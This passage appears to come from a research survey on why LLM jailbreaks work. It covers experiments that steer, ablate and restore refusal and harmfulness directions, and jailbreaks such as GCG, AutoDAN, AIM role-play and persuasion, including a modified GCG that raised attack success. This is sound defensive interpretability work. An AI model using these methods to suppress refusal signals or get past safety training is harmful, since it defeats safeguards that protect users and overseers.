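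To show cause, researchers have to change the shift itself and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. They have done this in three ways:

- Producing the shift in a harmful request, to see whether the model starts to comply.
- Undoing the shift in a jailbroken request, to see whether the model goes back to refusing.
- Undoing only part of the shift, to see which part matters.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two paired tests based on this logic. The "repair" test restores the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests that a role-play wrapper has removed. If refusals increase, that counts as evidence that losing the difference contributed to compliance. The "ablation" test removes the corresponding direction from the activations for plain harmful requests and checks whether refusals decrease. Both tests keep the prompt and generation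 settings fixed, so only the edited activations can explain a change.

Such tests need two controls. Any large edit can garble a model's output, so a vector has to do better than a random one of the same length. An edit that brings back refusals may make the model refuse everything, so researchers also need to try it on harmless requests.

### Rewarding prompts that move towards the harmless cluster

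*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* tests whether moving a harmful request along the acceptance direction makes a jailbreak more likely to succeed. GCG normally searches for a suffix that makes the reply more likely to open affirmatively. Lin and colleagues instead had it search for a suffix that moves the prompt's activation towards the harmless cluster, and they modified AutoDAN in the same way. They ran the original and modified attacks on all 520 AdvBench requests.

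| Model | GCG | GCG with reward | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 40.96% | 69.42% | 13.08% | 15.00% |
| Llama-2-13b | 26.15% | 62.31% | 5.19% | 4.81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.12% | 73.85% | 1.92% | 8.65% |
| Vicuna-7b | 99.62% | 98.85% | 99.42% | 99.42% |
| Gemma-7b | 62.31% | 80.77% | 59.81% | 46.15% |

GCG improved on every model except Vicuna, where it had almost no room to improve. The gain on Gemma is surprising because Gemma's harmful and harmless anchors barely separate in the plane that defines the direction. The direction evidently still carries some useful information there.

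AutoDAN's success rate rose little on most models and fell by almost 14 percentage points on Gemma. Lin and colleagues attribute the weak results to AutoDAN's reliance on random variation, which gives a new reward little influence over where its prompts end up. The distances on Llama-2-7b fit this explanation. The reward moved GCG's failed prompts from 17.8 to 57.8 units from the harmful centre, but AutoDAN's only from 15.5 to 21.7. However, a reward with little influence should barely change the success rate, so this doesn't explain the fall on Gemma.

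The same distances show that moving towards the harmless cluster isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Failed prompts from the rewarded GCG lie farther along the acceptance direction (57.8 units on average) than successful prompts from the original attack (45.0). This can happen when the prompt as a whole is no longer a harmful request. Lin and colleagues give the example of a suffix that in effect tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke. They count the resulting joke as a failure. To limit such cases, they stopped each search as soon as it succeeded.

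The experiment is also an indirect test of whether the shift causes compliance, because it changes the text of the prompt and therefore much else in the activations. The reward might help GCG find good suffixes even if the shift itself isn't what makes the model comply. Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

### Steering for harmless purposes

Developers sometimes steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) examined two such cases. They derived a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with an opening that agrees to help and one that refuses. They derived a second vector from 400 prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. They used no harmful requests to derive either vector.

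Both vectors made models give more harmful answers. With compliance steering, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 38.5% of 400 plain harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, up from 2% without steering. With JSON steering, Llama 2 7B did so for 11.5% of the requests, up from 0%. Steering also raised the success rate of Composition-of-Principles, a jailbreak in which an automated agent combines several persuasive strategies. On Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 77% to 95% with compliance steering and to 88.75% with JSON steering.

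Xiong and colleagues then plotted activations from layer 30 of Llama 3 8B and drew a line between the harmful and harmless prompts. JSON steering moved 58.2% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side of the line, and compliance steering moved 60.8%. If crossing the line caused compliance, the two vectors should have had similar effects on refusals. But on harmful requests from another benchmark, SorryBench, compliance steering cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while JSON steering cut it only to 83%. These rates come from a judge model trained for that benchmark. With a general refusal classifier, the rate without steering was only 25%, but compliance steering still lowered it much more (to 11%) than JSON steering did (to 23%).

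The plot is a rough guide because it uses t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances. Xiong and colleagues describe the line as only illustrative. They also suggest that steering could defeat refusal by changing how the reply begins. Steering changed the model's output probabilities most in the first few tokens of the reply, and if the model starts with a JSON bracket instead of an apology, it tends to continue answering. This could lead to a harmful answer even if the model still represented the request as harmful.

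### Building a vector for each jailbreak

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) used the shifts that jailbreaks themselves cause for steering. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, mostly from Wei and colleagues. One type asks for a Wikipedia article on the topic of the request, such as the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Another, "distractors", hides the request among harmless writing tasks, and a third has the model play AIM, an amoral chatbot. They also included GCG suffixes.

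Most of their tests used four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They repeated the main tests on three Llama models that resist most of these attacks.

For each type of jailbreak j, they calculated a jailbreak vector:

v_j = (1/|D|) Σ [ a(request with jailbreak j) − a(request alone) ]

Here D is a set of 282 requests, and a is the activation at the last instruction token in a middle layer (layer 16 in the 7B models, layer 20 in the 13B and 14B models). The jailbreak vector is therefore the average latent shift for that jailbreak type. They built vectors only for types that worked reasonably well, which left 12 to 14 types for each of the four susceptible models.

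The jailbreak vectors point in broadly similar directions. In each of the four models, every pair had a positive cosine similarity, and the averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Transformer activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated vectors can have a positive cosine similarity. Ball and colleagues checked for this with two comparison vectors, one for translating a request into Italian, which rarely works as a jailbreak, and one for the difference between happy and sad statements. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, although the gap was smaller in MPT.

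In a 2024 preprint of the study, Ball and colleagues applied PCA to the individual shifts, which clustered by jailbreak type. Even the GCG shifts formed a cluster, although every request had a different string of gibberish attached.

### Adding and subtracting the vectors

If the shift causes compliance, adding a jailbreak vector should make a model answer plain harmful requests. Ball and colleagues tested this on their 70 held-out requests. They also subtracted each vector from jailbroken requests, using 20 examples of each jailbreak type that they had not used to build that type's vector. They chose only examples where the jailbreak had succeeded, so the success rate before steering was 100%. Both tests used a random vector as a control.

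This table gives the attack success rate after steering. The rates for adding a jailbreak vector are the lowest and highest across vectors, and the rates for subtracting one are averages over all vectors and jailbreak types, including each vector's own type.

| Model | Jailbreak vector added | Random vector added | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 34–83% | 3% | 2.3% | 66% |
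| Vicuna 7B | 43–89% | 19% | 2.4% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 27–93% | 0% | 0.1% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 41–69% | 19% | 4.5% | 71% |

Adding the vectors worked far better than adding a random one, so the shift can produce compliance without any change to the prompt. But adding a vector doesn't have the same effect as using its jailbreak prompt. The AIM prompt succeeded on 97% of requests to Vicuna 13B, and its vector on 50%. In Qwen, a prompt that hides the request among poetry tasks succeeded on 30%, and its vector on 84%. Ball and colleagues scaled the vectors to a common length for steering, which may explain some of these differences.

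Subtraction is the more striking result because a vector taken from one type of jailbreak also works against types that look nothing like it. The GCG vector comes from meaningless suffixes, yet subtracting it stopped every tested example of every type in both Vicuna models and in Qwen. The preprint also reports that vectors transfer between jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues would attribute to competing objectives and ones they would attribute to mismatched generalization. The two explanations could therefore describe different ways of producing a similar internal change.

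Transfer wasn't perfect. In MPT, subtracting one of the Wikipedia vectors still let a jailbreak that bans punctuation and long words succeed on 55% of the examples. The Llama models gave similar results on fewer jailbreaks and at most 50 examples each. Subtracting jailbreak vectors left average success rates of 0% in Llama 2 13B, 2.5% in Llama 3 8B and 14% in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 57% to 85% for random vectors.

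The random vectors also stopped a sizeable minority of jailbreaks, partly by garbling the output. With one of them, Vicuna 13B answered every "distractors" prompt with a blank line, which counts as a failed attack. Most jailbreak vectors produced a direct refusal, so the difference in how many jailbreaks the two kinds of vector stopped probably understates how much their effects differ.

In Qwen, Ball and colleagues also repeated the subtraction at other layers. At layer 4, subtracting the jailbreak vectors left success rates of 63% to 74%, not much lower than the 77% for a random vector. At layers 15 and 25, it left between 0.4% and 28%. At layer 40, it left 25% to 43%, but many outputs were a single repeated token. A shift measured in an early layer may therefore have little to do with whether the model complies, and steering in the final layers is a poor way to test whether a shift causes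 compliance.

### Does subtraction undo the jailbreak or just force a refusal?

Subtracting a vector might restore refusals by making the model refuse every request. Subtraction also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen. In Qwen, where subtraction stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, the vectors at this strength seem to do more than reverse a jailbreak's effect.

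*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows that it matters which tokens are edited. It studies prefill jailbreaks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Adding a harmfulness direction at every token raised refusals of harmful requests to 58%, but the model also refused 40% of harmless ones. With the same vector added only within the response, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. None of the other layers and strengths tried for the edit at every token restored refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones.

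Ball and colleagues subtracted their vectors at every token. They used different jailbreaks and vectors, so the figures for prefill attacks don't apply directly to their results. But part of the effect they found could come from making the model more likely to refuse any request. Separating that from a reversal of the jailbreak's shift would require putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks, subtracting the vectors and counting the refusals.

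### Restoring the refusal signal to its normal level

Yu and colleagues undid the shift more precisely. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and hand-written templates on 400 HarmBench requests, using Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For each attack, they kept only the prompts that succeeded and calculated the average shift at each layer.

They compared these shifts with what they call the refusal feature, the difference between mean activations on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. All four attacks moved activations in roughly the opposite direction to the feature. The cosine similarities were well above those for a control direction, which they made by splitting the same prompts into two random groups. The pattern appeared at all but the earliest layers.

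Yu and colleagues then reset each jailbroken activation along this one direction:

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂ + m r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal feature scaled to length 1, and m is the average projection of the original harmful requests onto it. The first subtraction removes the component along r̂, as in directional ablation. The last term adds back the amount that a plain harmful request normally has.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the jailbroken request is at (2, 5) and has a projection of −1.4. If m is the harmful centre's projection of 2.8, the reset moves the request to (5.36, 2.48). Its projection is now that of a typical harmful request, but the change at right angles to r̂ remains. Subtracting the entire shift would return the request to its starting point at (5, 1).

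The reset sharply reduced the success of all four attacks on all three models. It worked even on Gemma 7B, whose harmful and harmless anchors barely separate at the final layer.

Resetting the refusal signal gives stronger evidence than pushing the model towards refusal by an arbitrary amount, because the reset raises the signal only to the level it would have had without the attack. The attacks therefore seem to depend on lowering the signal. However, some of them may also work in another way, such as by strengthening the model's tendency to follow instructions, and a normal refusal signal may be enough to override that effect.

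It is less clear whether the reset affects ordinary requests. Yu and colleagues report that scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, hardly changed. Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 7.07, and it would probably have fallen further if the model had begun refusing ordinary questions. However, in the text they describe the edit behind these scores as restoring the feature, while in the table they label it as ablation. Ablation weakens refusal, so it should leave ordinary answers intact anyway.

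### Undoing the shift except for harmfulness

Ball and colleagues' last experiment tests how much of the shift's effect comes from harmfulness. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words. The mean difference between the two versions' activations at the last instruction token gave a harmfulness vector h. They then removed its direction from each jailbreak vector:

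v_j′ = v_j − [ (v_j·h) / |h|² ] h

Each residual vector is at right angles to the harmfulness direction h, so subtracting it doesn't change a request's position along h at the steered layer. If jailbreaks work by lowering that position, the residual vectors should be worse at stopping them.

The table gives the average success rate after each kind of subtraction. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the full vector's advantage over a random vector remains after harmfulness is removed.

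| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness removed | Random vector | Advantage that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.28% | 47.95% | 66.15% | 28% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.44% | 39.74% | 56.54% | 31% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.11% | 29.58% | 61.25% | 52% |
| MPT 7B | 4.53% | 6.57% | 71.43% | 97% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00% | 58.31% | 80.29% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.07% | 35.37% | 57.22% | 51% |

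For Llama 3 8B, the paper's summary also gives 35.37% with harmfulness removed. This looks like a copying error, since the results for the two individual vectors (37.5% and 0%) average 18.75%.

Harmfulness accounts for most of the vectors' effect in the Vicuna models and Llama 2, and about half in Qwen and Llama 3.2. These are averages, and the results vary widely between jailbreaks. In Vicuna 13B, the residual vector for the jailbreak that bans punctuation and long words left only 10% of attacks successful. The residual vector for a jailbreak that asks for more examples in JSON left 71% successful, which is no better than a random vector.

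MPT is the exception, because removing harmfulness changed almost nothing. Its jailbreaks may work in some other way, or h may be a poor measure of harmfulness in MPT. Ball and colleagues tested their harmfulness vectors by adding them to harmless questions. In the examples they give, Vicuna 13B refused to say where to find online gardening communities, while MPT still listed peaceful ways to campaign for social change. If the vector doesn't trigger refusal in MPT, removing it from a jailbreak vector should make little difference.

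A similar doubt applies to the other models. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction may not capture everything a model represents about harm. Some of the remaining effect could come from representations of harm that h doesn't capture, so the last column doesn't reliably estimate how much other mechanisms contribute.

Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors reduced their cosine similarity only slightly. Most of what the vectors have in common is therefore something other than harmfulness as measured by h, even in models where harmfulness accounts for most of the vectors' effect on compliance. Cosine similarity alone is thus of little use for identifying which part of the shift makes the model comply.

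### Larger drops in harmfulness don't mean more successful jailbreaks

If jailbreaks worked only by weakening the model's representation of harmfulness, the ones that weaken it most should succeed most often. Ball and colleagues measured this weakening as the change in cosine similarity to h at the last instruction token. Successful jailbreaks lowered the similarity in most models, most in Vicuna 13B and least in MPT.

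But a larger drop did not necessarily mean a higher success rate. The "distractors" and poetry jailbreaks tended to cause the largest drops, yet poetry succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A role-play jailbreak that casts the model as an "evil confidant" caused a smaller drop in Qwen but succeeded on 96% of requests.

A threshold could explain part of this. Once harmfulness falls below the level that triggers refusal, lowering it further would not help the attacker. The poetry jailbreak could also fail for unrelated reasons, such as the model handling its four writing tasks badly. The evil confidant is harder to explain with a threshold, unless a small drop in harmfulness is enough to prevent refusal in Qwen. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model may still detect the harm but fail to refuse, or that the instruction to play a role outweighs refusal.

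The experiments support a causal role for the shift in most of the models tested. Adding it can make a model comply, and reversing it along a single direction is usually enough to restore refusals. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that a model answers a request because the request's representation has moved among those of harmless requests, since rewarded GCG prompts and JSON steering often caused that move without making the model comply. It is also unclear what the important direction represents. Ball and colleagues call theirs harmfulness and Yu and colleagues call theirs refusal, but both come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the two properties nearly always occur together in ordinary requests.

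## Whether the shifted signal is harmfulness or refusal

Zhao and colleagues argue that the overlap between harm and refusal undermines the usual reading of the latent shift, which is that jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless to the model. Many studies measure the shift at the last prompt token, just before the model starts to reply. Activations there could look alike for jailbroken and harmless requests only because the model is about to answer both rather than refuse.

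In the stop-sign example, the wrapped question might lie close to the hedge-pruning question only because the model is about to answer both. The model could still represent the wrapped question as harmful at an earlier token. If so, the shift would be poor evidence that the jailbreak had made the request look harmless to the model.

### Requests that the model gets wrong

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues looked for cases where only one was present. Models answer some plain harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to say how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

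At each layer, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored the activation h of each misjudged request:

s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, centre of answered harmless requests)

A positive score means the request falls in the refused harmful cluster. The average scores in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B gave opposite results at the two tokens.

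| Requests | Cluster at the last instruction token | Cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the user's text, the model's representations of requests cluster by harmfulness, while at the end of the template they cluster by whether the model refuses. Clustering by refusal appears in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. Refusals also drop when the template's closing tokens are deleted, which is consistent with the decision to refuse being represented at those tokens.

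The set of requests in the table changes from one token to the next. According to the paper's appendix, the "harmful but answered" requests for the last instruction token appear to be those the model answered when the closing tokens were missing. With the normal template, it would refuse many of them. One advantage of this choice is that the model then starts its reply from the last instruction token. The activations there led to an answer but still resembled those of refused harmful requests, so being about to answer doesn't always make a request look harmless.

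The clusters have another possible explanation, which Zhao and colleagues raise in their summary of the paper. The last prompt token might still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly for some requests. The model would then answer harmful requests represented as harmless and refuse harmless ones represented as harmful. Clustering can't rule this out, so the researchers turned to steering.

### Two directions from two tokens

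Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two is about 0.1. For comparison, activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction when the model refuses a request and −0.14 when it accepts one.

A cosine of 0.1 between the two directions is weak evidence that they represent different concepts. Both come largely from the same contrast, between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts. They differ mainly in the token at which the activations are taken. Activations at a fixed template token may vary along different dimensions from those at the end of a user's sentence, so even two directions for the same concept could have a low cosine.

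Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS-20B, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends heavily on the token at which the refusal direction is read. Their cosine similarity was 0.98 when both were read at the same instruction token, but only 0.16 when the refusal direction was read further downstream. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the 0.98 to overlap between the prompts used to build the two directions.

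Ordinary steering doesn't distinguish the directions either, since both can make a model refuse harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made Llama 3 refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, though, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a stronger harmfulness signal is sometimes not enough to trigger refusal.

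### The reply-inversion test

What was needed was a task in which representing a request as more harmful makes the model *less* likely to produce a refusing word. Zhao and colleagues built one as follows:

1. They take a request and add a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. They run the model without steering. A harmless request should get "No", and a harmful one should get "Certainly".
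3. They add or subtract one of the two directions while the model processes the prompt.
4. They count how often the answer changes.

If adding a direction makes the model represent a harmless request as harmful, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". If the direction only promotes refusing words, the answer should stay at "No". These are the results for Qwen2:

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer expected without steering | Effect of steering |
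|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness | No | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal | No | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness | Certainly | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal | Certainly | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The two directions clearly have different effects, and Llama 3 gave similar results. These effects are much better evidence than the low cosine, because the harmfulness direction changes the answer as a change in represented harm should.

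The test is less informative about the refusal direction. Adding this direction might make the model represent the request as more harmful and also push it towards words such as "No". If the push towards "No" were stronger, the answer would stay the same despite the change in represented harm. The results therefore don't show that the refusal direction carries no information about harm.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the two directions differently, adding the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the inversion question but the refusal direction to every input token, including the template's closing tokens. When they restricted the refusal direction to the instruction, it had almost no effect. They also used a different inversion question for Llama 3, because the smaller models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

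A follow-up experiment removes the mismatch. It computes the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several neighbouring tokens and adds each direction to the same part of the prompt. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last instruction token was the most effective at changing "No" to "Certainly". This supports the claim that harmfulness is easiest to read at that token.

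Attempts to repeat the test on newer models have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which gave the vector the same length as a random control, the harmfulness direction flipped no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues compared their two directions mainly with each other, so a random control would be useful in the original experiment too.

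*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) applies the same task to individual attention heads. To separate heads that recognise harm from heads that carry out the refusal, it scales each head's output and checks whether the model's judgement of harm changes.

### Scoring each type of jailbreak

With two signals to measure, it is possible to ask which of them a jailbreak lowers. Zhao and colleagues give each prompt two scores, which they call its "beliefs" of harmfulness and refusal:

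Δ_harmful = (1/L) Σ [ cos(h_inst, μ_harmful) − cos(h_inst, μ_harmless) ]

Δ_refuse = (1/L) Σ [ cos(h_post, μ_refused) − cos(h_post, μ_accepted) ]

The sums run over the model's L layers. h_inst is the activation at the last instruction token, h_post is the activation at the last prompt token, and each μ is the centre of a cluster at the same token and layer. Despite the name, a belief score only measures which of two cluster centres an activation is closer to in angle.

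The two-dimensional example from earlier shows how the calculation works at one layer. The plain harmful request at (5, 1) has a cosine of 0.98 with the harmful centre and 0.38 with the harmless one, so its score is 0.60. The jailbroken version at (2, 5) has cosines of 0.69 and 0.98, so its score is −0.29, which puts it on the harmless side.

On real models, the scores differ by type of attack. With GCG suffixes and role-play templates, the refusal score generally falls below zero while the harmfulness score often stays high. With persuasion, the harmfulness score is sometimes negative too. By these measures, a suffix or template can stop the refusal without making the request look harmless to the model, and persuasion can also change how the model represents the request.

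A likely reason is that persuasion, like PAIR, rewrites the request itself. In the paper's example, a request for a plan to hack a government database becomes a hypothetical exercise in cybersecurity education, so the new text contains more content that really is harmless.

### Latent Guard as a check

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a classifier, Latent Guard, which labels a prompt harmful if Δ_harmful is positive and harmless if it is negative. They tested it on successful jailbreaks, so its accuracy on each attack is also the share of that attack's successful prompts that stay on the harmful side at the last instruction token.

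| Model | Suffixes | Templates | Persuasion | Plain harmful, answered | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In all three models, nearly all the suffix attacks got past refusal while the request still counted as harmful. Persuasion moved between a quarter and almost three-fifths of requests to the harmless side, so even this attack often succeeded without reversing the harmfulness signal. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe prompts, caught at most 17.8% of the persuasion attacks.

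Templates fit the account in both Llama models but not in Qwen2, where almost half the successful ones were on the harmless side. Plain harmful requests are also a problem for the account, because in Llama 3 and Qwen2 more than 40% of those the model answered counted as harmless. The model may have answered these because it failed to recognise the harm, which the objection was meant to rule out.

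High accuracy on a jailbreak doesn't always mean that the model still recognises the harm in the request. The tests include harmless requests that models refuse, but no harmless requests inside the same suffixes and templates. If a template full of swearing makes every request look harmful, Latent Guard will score 100% on it without detecting anything about the request. The position of the request could also matter, since the paper's example template puts the request at the end, so the last instruction token belongs to the harmful request.

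### Matched requests inside the same wrapper

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* provides the missing control for role-play. It puts a harmful request and a harmless counterpart on the same topic into the same wrapper, then takes the mean difference δ between the activations of the two groups. It compares δ with r, the same difference without the wrapper:

retention = δ·r / |r|²

A value of 1 means the difference along r is as large as before, and 0 means none of it remains. The study calculates the value once over the tokens of the request and once over the template tokens that introduce the reply.

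When role-play stopped the refusal, retention in late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, retention at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30.

The figures fit the claim that harmfulness survives while refusal weakens. But retention over the request is high partly because some of the wrapper, including the rules for the reply, comes after the request, and later text in a transformer like this cannot affect the activations of earlier tokens. Zhao and colleagues read activations at the end of the user's text, which can reflect the whole wrapper.

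The plain prompts also included a system message (a general instruction placed before the user's text), which the wrapped ones lacked, except for Gemma 2 9B, which received no system message in either case. Gemma's retention figures were 0.80 and 0.11, so the pattern doesn't depend on that difference.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that attacks differ in which signal they suppress. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, DAN lowers the refusal signal, PAIR lowers the harmfulness signal, and an attack that hides the request in code lowers both.

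### How far the objection reaches

Zhao and colleagues call their paper an existence proof, and the three main models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their cut-off between harmful and harmless is also a simplification. A threshold of zero assigns each activation to the closer cluster centre, but they note that the clusters may overlap and that the best threshold may not be zero. A different threshold would change how many persuasion prompts count as disguised.

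The scores also depend on the requests used to locate the clusters, which is a larger problem. Without extra examples, Latent Guard on Qwen2 caught only 20% to 51% of unsafe texts in the eight categories of an OpenAI moderation dataset. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50 for sexual content, raised this to 83% to 95%. Llama 3 improved by a similar amount. A prompt can therefore get a negative harmfulness score because it differs from the requests used to locate the clusters. This could apply to persuasion prompts, which are long and courteous, unlike the blunt commands in AdvBench.

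The harmfulness direction also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. In the reply-inversion task, subtracting the hate, harassment and violence direction made the model answer "No" to all the test requests in that category. Subtracting the political campaigning direction instead had this effect on only 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction across categories had it on 52%.

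Fine-tuning provides the strongest evidence that a model's harmfulness signal can persist when its behaviour changes. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model began to answer other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed.

The same experiment also weakens the simplest version of the objection, that activations at the last prompt token reflect only whether the model is about to accept. After fine-tuning, the model accepted both harmful and harmless requests, so by that account the two groups should have looked alike at that token. But adding the difference between their mean activations still caused the model to refuse harmless requests. Something linked to harm or refusal therefore remained there even when the model was going to answer.

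*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* looks for a refusal direction while holding harm constant. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29 when a mild opening was written into its reply. The mean difference between these groups was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction (cosine 0.06), as Zhao and colleagues' account would suggest. But this difference predicted refusal only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.65). Adding it under the full attack restored refusals for at most 7% of harmful requests, far fewer than adding the harmfulness direction did. Once harm is held constant, there may be no single direction that reliably predicts or restores refusal.

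Findings on harmless requests that models refuse may conflict. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) projects activations at layer 11 onto a refusal direction found with Arditi and colleagues' method. In this projection, the wrongly refused requests overlap with requests that the model answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests cluster with other refused requests at the last prompt token. The choice of layer may explain the difference, because Llama 2 showed the refusal pattern only in its later layers.

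Harmfulness and refusal can be separate signals and still influence each other. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping only along the harmfulness direction reproduced about a third of the full swap's effect on the refusal signal, while swapping along random directions had almost no effect. Harmfulness therefore affects the refusal signal in this model, but much else does too.

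### Rewording the earlier findings

How much the objection affects an earlier study depends on where that study read the activations. Zhao and colleagues list Ball and colleagues' preprint among the studies that used activations at the last prompt token, but the published version uses those at the last instruction token.

| Study | Token | What the measurement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Last input token, at the final layer | Successful jailbreaks tend to look more like requests that the model will answer |
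| Arditi and colleagues | Closing tokens for the direction; last token for the suffix test | The suffix suppresses a signal that controls refusal |
| Yu and colleagues | Last prompt token, as described by Zhao and colleagues | Four attacks suppress the refusal signal, and restoring it blocks most of them |
| Ball and colleagues | Last instruction token, in a middle layer | Many successful jailbreaks weaken the measured harmfulness signal |

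Lin and colleagues' conclusion needs the most rewording, because distances measured at that token and layer can't show that a jailbreak changed how the model represents harm. "Acceptance direction" is a good name for what they measured, but the measurements don't justify calling its far end "harmless". The findings of Arditi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues are valid if "refusal" means only the direction's effect on behaviour. Restoring the signal can restore refusal whether or not the model ever stopped representing the request as harmful.

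The objection mostly does not apply to Ball and colleagues' result. They found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of their models. This is compatible with Latent Guard, because a jailbreak can weaken the signal and still leave the request closer to the harmful centre than to the harmless one. Ball and colleagues measured the size of the drop, while Latent Guard records only whether the request crossed the midpoint.

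For requests written in a cipher or another encoding, it is still unclear whether the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal fails. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tried to test this with a probe, but that part of the work was withdrawn. The paper points out that if the encoding degrades the model's representation of harm, the model needs more or better safety data, but if the representation is intact, the fix has to change how the model uses it.

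## Jailbreaks that succeed without resembling harmless requests

Optimized suffixes can stop a refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful at the end of the user's text. Several studies go further and argue that the representations of successful jailbreaks don't move into the region of harmless requests. They differ on where the representations move instead, and on whether all jailbreaks move to the same region.

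### An early observation in Vicuna

The idea dates from *Representation Engineering* (2023), in which Zou, Phan and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B. They paired 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench with 64 ordinary ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and ran PCA on the differences between their activations. The resulting direction separated new harmful and harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy.

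Zou and colleagues then used two attacks on Vicuna, an instruction to begin its response with "Sure here's" and a ready-made GCG suffix. Its refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 99% to 65% with the first and to 16% with the second. The direction's accuracy stayed above 90% under both, so they concluded that Vicuna's compliance was not caused by perceiving the instructions as safe.

A steering test pushed each of Vicuna's activations further towards whichever side it already leaned, harmful or harmless. Under the suffix attack, refusals of harmful instructions rose from 16% to 83%, while Vicuna still followed 92% of harmless instructions, down from 98%. This could hardly have worked if the suffix had erased the difference between harmful and harmless instructions.

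The observation is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only two attack strings on one early model. AdvBench and ShareGPT also differ in style, so the direction may partly track style, and adding a suffix doesn't change the style of the original request. Vicuna is also one of the models in which Lin and colleagues later found jailbreaks that move away from the harmless cluster.

### What the rival pictures predict

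Later work suggests at least four alternatives to the harmless-shift account.

| Picture | Where a successful jailbreak should lie | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless shift | Near harmless requests | Jailbreaks remain easy to tell from harmless requests in the same wrapper |
| Separate state | Apart from both harmless requests and refused harmful ones | Jailbreaks overlap with harmless requests in the layers that control refusal |
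| Override | On the harmful side, with a second signal added | Removing the second signal doesn't restore refusal |
| Upstream trace | Possibly near harmless requests at the end of the prompt, but still harmful at earlier tokens | The earlier tokens look harmless too |
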